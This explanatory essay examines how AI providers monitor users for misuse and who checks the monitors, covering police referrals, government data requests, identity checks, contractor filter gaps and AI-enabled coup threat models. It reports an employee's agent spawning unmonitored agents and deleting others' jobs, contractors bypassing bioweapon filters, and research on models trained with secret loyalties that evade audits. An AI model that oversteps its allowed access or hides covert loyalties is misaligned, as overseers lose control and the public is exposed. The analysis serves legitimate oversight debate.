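A malicious organisation can clear itself by reporting a false alarm. Suppose a system produces 1,000 Safety Cases. In 900 of them everyone is innocent, in 90 a rogue employee or a thief is misusing an honest organisation's account, and in ten the organisation itself is malicious. The honest organisations clear the 900 innocent cases, confirm misuse in 80 of the 90, and wrongly clear the other ten. The malicious organisations report their ten cases as false alarms. Malicious organisations now account for ten of the 920 cleared cases, or 1.1%, compared with 1% of all cases before the review. The review has exposed most of the insiders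 and thieves, but the provider is almost no closer to finding the malicious organisations.

Anthropic has already seen a similar case, in which the operator of the chikungunya platform was hiding the scientists' requests. An alert sent only to the operator would have warned the person evading the safeguards.

If the provider saw only a flag's category and severity, it would know that something might be wrong, but not whether the flag was correct. Ten categories and three levels of severity give 30 possible signals, which carry at most about 4.9 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 30), while a page of conversation contains thousands of bits. Sending so little information protects the customer's secrets well, but a vaccine project and a weapons project could produce the same signal. The provider would then risk either suspending a laboratory that makes vaccines or believing a false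 explanation from one that makes weapons.

OpenAI lets customers share the relevant content to appeal or to explain legitimate activity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that the company had given few details of how it would handle false positives. A customer's refusal to share would be weak evidence of misuse, because some customers, such as law firms, may have a legal duty to refuse.

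For the most serious cases, the provider and the customer could agree in advance on an independent reviewer with the right clearance, who would read only the flagged conversations and report only whether the suspicion seemed justified. The provider could require a review after, say, the customer had dismissed three severe flags in the same category. One more person would read the material, but the provider would no longer have to choose between trusting the customer and suspending it.

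These designs protect the organisation's secrets better than its employees' privacy. A worker may mind a manager reading a conversation more than a stranger at Anthropic reading it, especially if it concerns an illness, a pregnancy or a complaint against that manager. Employers can often read workplace accounts anyway, but a Safety Case gives them a reason to look. An employer could reduce the harm by letting only a few security staff open flagged conversations and forbidding them to pass on anything unrelated to the flag.

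### What consumers are offered

People with personal accounts have none of these options. OpenAI's zero data retention does not cover its consumer plans, whether free or paid, and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards requires an eligible organisation. Tom's Guide compared what four companies do with consumers' conversations:

| Service | Human review | How long some data can remain |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Staff may review even Temporary Chats for abuse | Temporary Chats generally 30 days |
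| Gemini | Reviewers read some chats, after Google disconnects them from the account | Reviewed chats up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity |
| Copilot | Users cannot opt out completely | No period given |
| Claude | Conversations flagged for safety can be used to enforce policies | Incognito Chats generally 30 days |

Users can stop these companies from training models on their future conversations, but that setting does not prevent safety reviews. Someone who turns it on may wrongly believe that nobody can read what they type.

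Commercial pressure probably explains some of the difference. Banks could refuse to buy Fable 5 until Anthropic changed its terms, but one person cancelling a subscription can't exert that pressure. The business designs also depend on someone other than the suspect being able to investigate, such as a company security team that can review an employee's conversations. With a personal account, the customer is usually also the suspect, so alerting only the customer would achieve little unless a thief was using the account.

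Consumers could still have better protection than they do now. A provider could run its classifiers in sealed hardware and delete unflagged conversations after a short period. It could show reviewers only the passages that triggered a flag, and make them record a reason before opening the rest. It could also tell users afterwards that someone had read their conversation, delaying the notice if it would spoil an investigation. Most people would never receive one, which might reassure them more than a privacy policy does.

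### Passports and faces

Identity checks create a record of things a user can't easily change, such as a passport, or can't replace at all, such as a face. By contrast, a user can delete a conversation they regret, at least from view, and can replace a stolen password in a minute.

Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona for identity checks, so users of either service may have to trust a company they did not choose. In February 2026, security researchers reported finding some of Persona's code exposed online, and Persona disputed their account. Exposed code is much less serious for users than exposed passports would be. But a provider's promises about its own logs do not cover how an outside firm handles the identity documents it checks.

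Identity documents are safest if nobody keeps them, so after a successful check the identity firm could delete the images and store only the result, the date and a code derived from the passport number. The code would reveal whether someone had used the same passport twice. The firm should calculate it with a secret key, stored separately, because passport numbers are so short that a thief could match an ordinary hash by trying every possible number. Deletion also has a drawback for users, who may have to submit everything again if they appeal against a failed check.

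A provider may not need to know the user's name. The identity firm could give each person a different code for each AI service. The same person would always have the same code on Claude, so Anthropic could connect their accounts and enforce a ban, but Anthropic and OpenAI could not compare codes to combine what they knew about that person. They also could not share lists of banned users unless the identity firm matched the codes for them.

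The code would hide the virologist's name while a reviewer considered an ambiguous flag. If the review found strong evidence of a planned attack, the provider could ask the identity firm to reveal whose code it was. The firm would need a rule for when to agree, and someone other than the provider would need to decide whether the evidence met it.

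## What power does monitoring give to whoever runs it?

The provider currently makes nearly all the decisions about monitoring. It chooses what its monitor looks for and what to do about the people the monitor flags, and it could make those choices for reasons unrelated to preventing harm. Letting someone outside the company decide when to reveal a user's name would take one decision away from the provider.

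### Knowing, denying and reporting

Monitoring lets a provider learn what other people are working on. In February 2026, OpenAI described a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who wanted ChatGPT's help with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), the user also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, and OpenAI inferred a large, sustained police effort to suppress dissent.

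Exposing that effort probably helped the people it targeted. But if an American company can discover a covert police operation from one person's editing requests, a provider can also learn a business's plans from what the business asks. If the provider started developing vaccines itself, it could learn from the vaccine laboratory's questions which approaches had failed and when the laboratory hoped to begin trials.

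This power grows as the optimiser becomes more useful, because people hand over more of their work, and an agent that runs a whole project needs the project's files. A better optimiser also greatly reduces the work of reading the records. In 2026, Anthropic had a Claude model examine every user message in about 133 million exchanges, which no team of employees could have done.

A provider can also deny people the optimiser, sometimes without their knowledge. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it passed some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model without telling users. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that critics found the rule in a 319-page safety document. Anthropic apologised within days and promised to tell users whenever this happened. It kept the restriction, partly because its terms forbid customers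 to build competing AI systems and partly, it said, to stop foreign adversaries from eroding the American lead in chips and software.

Anthropic's rule let the company use its best model to improve its own AI, while customers got a weaker one for some of the same work. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, argued that the company with the best model should instead stop using it for frontier AI research while everyone else kept access.

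A provider that wanted to punish a critic could use a real flag from the monitor as a pretext. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million users, a fairly accurate monitor flagged about 10,000 innocent people. The provider could check whether the critic was one of them and enforce the rule strictly in that one case. The critic would struggle to prove retaliation, because the monitor really had flagged them. Losing access also does more harm as the optimiser improves. A journalist who lost a mediocre chatbot in 2023 could manage without it, but one whose competitors all have highly capable AI research assistants may be unable to keep up.

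Finally, a provider can report people to the state. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) mentions sharing intelligence about misuse with authorities where appropriate, and most people would want it to report hackers. A dissident who asks how to organise a banned protest is not planning serious harm, but the government that banned the protest may want the conversation and the name. OpenAI answers government requests only if they are legally valid and consistent with international human rights norms, or in an emergency where someone could die or be seriously injured. The human rights condition gives it grounds to protect the dissident, though refusing may endanger its staff in that country or lose it customers there. This power also grows as assistants get better at understanding people, because people then confide in them more.

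### Two decisions about the police

On 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Florida told Claude that she was about to "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. At about 1 a.m. the next day, she mentioned a new gun and a last chance, according to the arrest report quoted in Asianet Newsable's *‘I’m Going To Shoot Up The Sheriff’s’*. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, and an employee read it. According to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), the company judged the threat credible and told the police. Deputies detained her at home without incident.

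The Florida woman told investigators that she used Claude as a diary, and RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem* says she reportedly denied intending an attack. The charge is a second-degree felony. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* explains that the law covers written threats made in a way that lets another person view them. A paper diary in a drawer might not meet that condition, so the prosecution may depend on Anthropic's reviewers being able to read what she wrote.

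OpenAI had made the opposite decision in June 2025, when its monitor flagged an 18-year-old in British Columbia for conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some wanted to warn the police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*. Managers decided not to warn them, and OpenAI banned the account. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, six of them at a school. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

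OpenAI's threshold for a referral was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (quoted in CityNews, *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026). OpenAI said it had found no credible or imminent planning, but Wilkins writes that the attacker relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the shooting.

Anthropic's published threshold is lower. Its privacy policy of 10 September lets it disclose data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. The harm need not be imminent or involve physical injury, whereas the company's guidance on government requests had described a narrower exception for emergencies that might cause imminent physical harm or death.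 Tech Jacks Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8* adds that the broader clause covers only consumer plans, so it would not apply to the technician's account at the laboratory.

The different thresholds may not explain the different decisions. The Florida messages named a target, said the attack was about to happen and mentioned a gun, so they would probably have met OpenAI's threshold too. In March 2026, OpenAI reported a Florida man to the FBI for talking about killing his ex-girlfriend. He pleaded guilty to charges that included written threats to kill and received eight years' probation. Hindsight also distorts the comparison, because we know what happened in Tumbler Ridge but can't know what the woman in Florida would have done.

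Since the shooting, companies have been under strong pressure to report more. Canada's minister for AI summoned OpenAI's officials, and Townhall's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Mass Shooter for Violent Content* (2026) reported that Ottawa might impose rules on when platforms must alert the police. OpenAI said it was reviewing its criteria. In September British Columbia sued the company in California for failing to warn anyone, and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) says the lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of not delivering the reforms it promised after the attack. A provider can expect to be sued if it stays silent before a massacre but runs a much smaller risk if it sends the police to an innocent person's home, so it has a reason to report doubtful cases.

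### A higher or a lower threshold?

The case for a lower threshold for reporting users to the police is that the police have information the provider lacks. Officers had once removed guns from the Tumbler Ridge attacker's home and later returned them, and they knew about a history of mental illness, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's ban of Canada school shooter's account raises scrutiny*. OpenAI had to judge credibility from the conversations alone. If it had passed them on, someone might have connected them with what the police already knew. Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies youth violence at the University of Ottawa, called the decision not to report them "a missed opportunity".

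The same facts can support the other side, since the police already had serious warnings and did not prevent the attack. Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, told the newspaper that AI companies should not become a private surveillance arm of the police. OpenAI also pointed out that unannounced visits from officers can be distressing.

An invented example shows how a looser reporting threshold can affect many more innocent people. Suppose a provider's staff review 10,000 conversations about violence in a year, and ten come from people who will attack someone. A strict threshold produces 50 reports, four of them about attackers. A looser one produces 2,000 reports, nine of them about attackers. The looser threshold therefore finds five more attackers but reports 1,945 more innocent people, or 389 for each extra attacker. If the police can stop only one attacker in ten, that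 becomes 3,890 innocent people for each extra attack prevented. Some of them would get a polite phone call, and others might face armed officers. People with violent thoughts might also stop discussing them with an assistant that could have calmed them down.

The requirement that a threat be "imminent" seems the weakest part of OpenAI's test. It makes sense as a condition for sending officers to a home immediately, but the Tumbler Ridge attack came about eight months after the ban. That was enough time for a slower response, such as a call from a trained officer or a check on whether there were guns in the home. A provider could still require a threat to be credible and let its urgency determine whom to contact.

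Where possible, someone other than the threatened party should decide whether to report a threat. In August 2026 a Claude user in San Francisco threatened Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and wrote that he had bought a rifle. Anthropic notified the police, who did not arrest him. Reporting him was reasonable, but a company is unlikely to judge a threat against its own boss as impartially as a threat against a stranger.

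### What governments ask for

Governments can also request a user's data. A *content request*, such as a search warrant, covers prompts and responses, while a *non-content request* covers names, email addresses and other account details.

| Company and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
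| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Anthropic received no requests for data in the first half of 2025 and 22 in the second, the latest period for which it has published figures. It handed over data for both content requests and for seven of the 20 others. It also received seven requests to preserve data while an agency sought legal authority to obtain it. In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data for 62 of its 75 content requests and one of its ten emergency requests.

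These numbers are tiny for services with hundreds of millions of users, but they are rising fast. OpenAI received 71 requests in the second half of 2024, and its *Trust & transparency* lists 794 for the first half of 2026.

The table leaves out reports that a company makes on its own initiative, so it omits the Florida case. Most of those reports concern child sexual abuse. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 of these and Anthropic sent 15,079 to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes them to the police. Few people object to them, and over 80% of Anthropic's came from matching files against known illegal images, which needs little judgement. But they show that a provider can already search its traffic for one kind of material and report it in bulk.

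The public can learn very little about national security requests. Anthropic may say only that it received between 0 and 99 in 2024, and it publishes the range a year late. OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249. Readers can't tell from these ranges whether a company received no requests or dozens.

### When the state chooses the users

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could deny people a model without asking anyone for data, whether or not those people had done anything suspicious. It imposed export controls, which restrict the technology that foreign countries and people may receive, on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restricted access to both models (Jangadost, *Anthropic Restricts Access to New AI Models Following U.S. Government Order*). Users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls (Stratfor, *Anthropic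 To Restore Access To Fable 5 AI Model*, 2026).

The government also influenced who could use OpenAI's next model. OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners, according to Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request*. Stratfor's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI To Limit Release of Next Frontier Model* (2026) described these partners as government-approved organisations. There are good reasons to give defenders a dangerous model first, but a government that approves each user could exclude its critics. Identity checks would make this easier, since a provider that knows who its users are can obey an order to block particular people or nationalities.

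These interventions were public, so people could argue about them. Secret pressure on the monitor would be harder to resist. Anthropic trains its classifiers from a written policy. A government could ask a provider to add a few lines to such a policy, for example to describe questions about a banned movement. The provider would then retrain the classifier and send officials the matching conversations with the users' names. A provider that had built its monitor to catch the technician would already have every component it needed to do this. The model would answer as before, so users would notice nothing, and a secrecy order could stop employees from telling them.

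A provider can refuse a government's demands, but it may lose business as a result. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic objected to contract language that it said would let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which limited the use of its products by military agencies and defence contractors, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. The American Civil Liberties Union filed a brief supporting Anthropic. According to MLex's *ACLU, others support Anthropic's US challenge to security risk label* (2026), the brief warned that agencies already collect Americans' data in bulk, partly by buying it, without court oversight. If the dispute had been secret, Anthropic would have had the same financial reasons to give in, but no public allies.

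### Who monitors the provider's own people?

The people who work most closely with a powerful model can be the ones monitored least. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters, along with the records of flagged conversations. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and outside vendors had vetted them. Anthropic admitted that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

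Anthropic then searched the old transcripts with Claude Sonnet 5, which rated 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the transcripts from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public.

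The conclusion is plausible, but the search was least thorough where a clever insider would hide misuse. Anyone whose job is to ask for harmful answers could easily explain a real attempt as part of that job. If one of the 378 exercise transcripts had contained a real attempt, a random sample of 30 would have had about an 8% chance of including it. The transcripts from Anthropic's own teams seem to have counted as innocent mainly because of who wrote them.

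In the second incident, discovered in April 2026, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block biological misuse. Nobody took the model's weights or customers' data. Anthropic shut off access within 90 minutes of learning about the incident, but it learned from an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks.

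Monitoring of full employees has gaps too. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not monitor. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources, and the agent launched more unmonitored agents. Anthropic found out when the agent deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident. The company acknowledged that its monitoring still did not cover all employees. It aims for an "eyes on everything" system that would record all critical AI development and search the records for worrying behaviour by staff as well as by AI.

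### Leaders above the monitor

Even complete records of employees' activity would not guard against misuse by the company's leaders if those leaders controlled the records. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. They think the most likely culprits are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects.

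*AI-enabled coups*, as summarised by its publisher, Forethought, notes that even dictators rely on others, because armies need personnel and governments need civil servants. Those people can refuse an order or leak it. AI that surpassed the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could replace many of them. The summary gives three ways this could happen. Leaders could build an AI workforce loyal only to them, somebody could give AI systems a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, or a few people could keep the most dangerous abilities for themselves.

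A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes leaders within AI projects as the greatest risk for secret loyalties, especially if they have already replaced their employees with loyal AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model and gradually start using it to gain power. An ordinary monitor would offer little protection because the executive could exclude the project from monitoring. At Anthropic, the internal-use setting disabled safeguards for almost a year, although no one intended harm.

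A chief executive who has a plan for a coup but no army still needs people to occupy buildings and arrest opponents. This obstacle lasts only while soldiers do most of the fighting, and it is much weaker for a head of state, who already has an army. Competition also limits a leader, who cannot easily overpower everyone if rivals have similar models. But Anthropic already has an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that it does not plan to release. The advantage is small today, but it could grow if companies keep their best models to speed up their own research.

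Anthropic's August risk report rates the risk that an insider deliberately builds a harmful goal into its models as low. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, its reasons are that such a person would have to evade the company's monitoring and still succeed, and that people motivated by self-interest are unlikely to try. The post finds this argument unsatisfying. Self-interest seems a particularly poor safeguard against a coup, which would benefit its leader enormously if it worked, and the person in charge of the monitoring could evade it much more easily than others could.

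A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting such a coup would also make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power, because they would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and could not easily use people to control it. This might deter a cautious leader, but a reckless one would add the danger of an AI takeover to that of the coup.

Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share frontier models with several independent groups. They also want governments to oversee these projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one provider. Sharing the models conflicts with keeping dangerous abilities away from malicious users. Monitoring can ease this conflict because a provider can safely give more people access if it can notice when one of them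 asks for help with a weapon.

### Checks on the monitor

Each of the usual remedies limits somebody's power by relying on somebody else.

| Check | What it can prevent | Whom we still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs that reviewers cannot alter | Staff reading conversations in secret | Whoever runs the log, and whoever is supposed to read it |
| Approval by two people | One person acting alone | Both people, and any boss who could pressure them |
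| Separate teams for detection and punishment | An investigator acting on a personal suspicion | The executive above both teams |
| Published rules | Unannounced changes in what the provider flags or reports | The provider to follow them |
| Outside audit | Failures that the provider has missed or hidden | The auditor, and the provider to hand over the right records |
| Courts | Unlawful demands and arbitrary treatment | Judges, and a government that obeys them |

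Anthropic logs reviewers' access to the conversations it retains for its most capable models, and reviewers cannot suppress that log. This should deter a reviewer who wants to look up a neighbour, but it offers much less protection against administrators. Neumann warned in 1999 that privileged insiders could, without an accomplice, create invisible accounts or act below the level that logs record. Giving an outside body a copy of the log would stop the provider from rewriting it later, but no log can show actions that the software never recorded, as happened on the contractor platforms.

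Two-person approval is most valuable for changes to the monitor itself. If a second team had needed to approve the internal-use setting for 50,000 contractors, someone might have asked why outsiders needed it. The rule works only if the second person can safely say no, which is doubtful when the request comes from the chief executive. It would also lose much of its value if AI systems gave the approvals, because two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake and may have the same hidden loyalty.

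When OpenAI handled the Tumbler Ridge account, staff debated the conversations and managers made the decision. This kind of separation can protect users from an overzealous investigator, but it can also let managers suppress a warning. Moving the final decision outside the company would make it more independent, but it would also show the conversation to more people.

Publishing the rules worked quite well for Fable 5. The people affected by its restriction on AI development could not see it operating, but it was in a public document, and critics forced a change within days of the release. Published rules can still be weak. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "no hard commitments". The company has also changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons from AI that could significantly help an attacker to AI that could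 replace scarce human experts. Outsiders could notice and criticise this change because it was published, but they had no power to block it.

Outside auditors can publicly contradict a provider. METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic's claim in February 2026 that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report did not adequately support that claim. METR relied partly on private material that Anthropic had chosen to share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can demand an outside review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out. Anthropic did have a Claude model review part of the August report. That review included the useful criticism that the company had redacted an important incident in full, but a model Anthropic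 controls is a poor substitute for an independent auditor.

A secret loyalty would be particularly hard for auditors to detect. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) trained models of three sizes to covertly favour a particular person or group, then tested them with auditing methods that rely only on questioning a model and reading its answers. These methods found few of the loyalties, and missed most of them even when the auditors knew whom the model was serving. Checking the training data reliably identified the planted examples. Auditors therefore need to see how the provider built the model, and they would probably need the same access to detect a monitor that someone had secretly redirected.

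Only courts, among these checks, can order a government or a company to stop, but they are slow. Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon's label was still unresolved in June, while the export controls were imposed and lifted in less than three weeks. Courts also depend on someone knowing enough to complain. Anthropic tells users when a government requests their data unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency, so a dissident under a secret order may never learn there was anything to challenge. A law could make each secrecy order expire after a fixed period unless a judge renewed it, so that the dissident would eventually find out, though perhaps only after an arrest.
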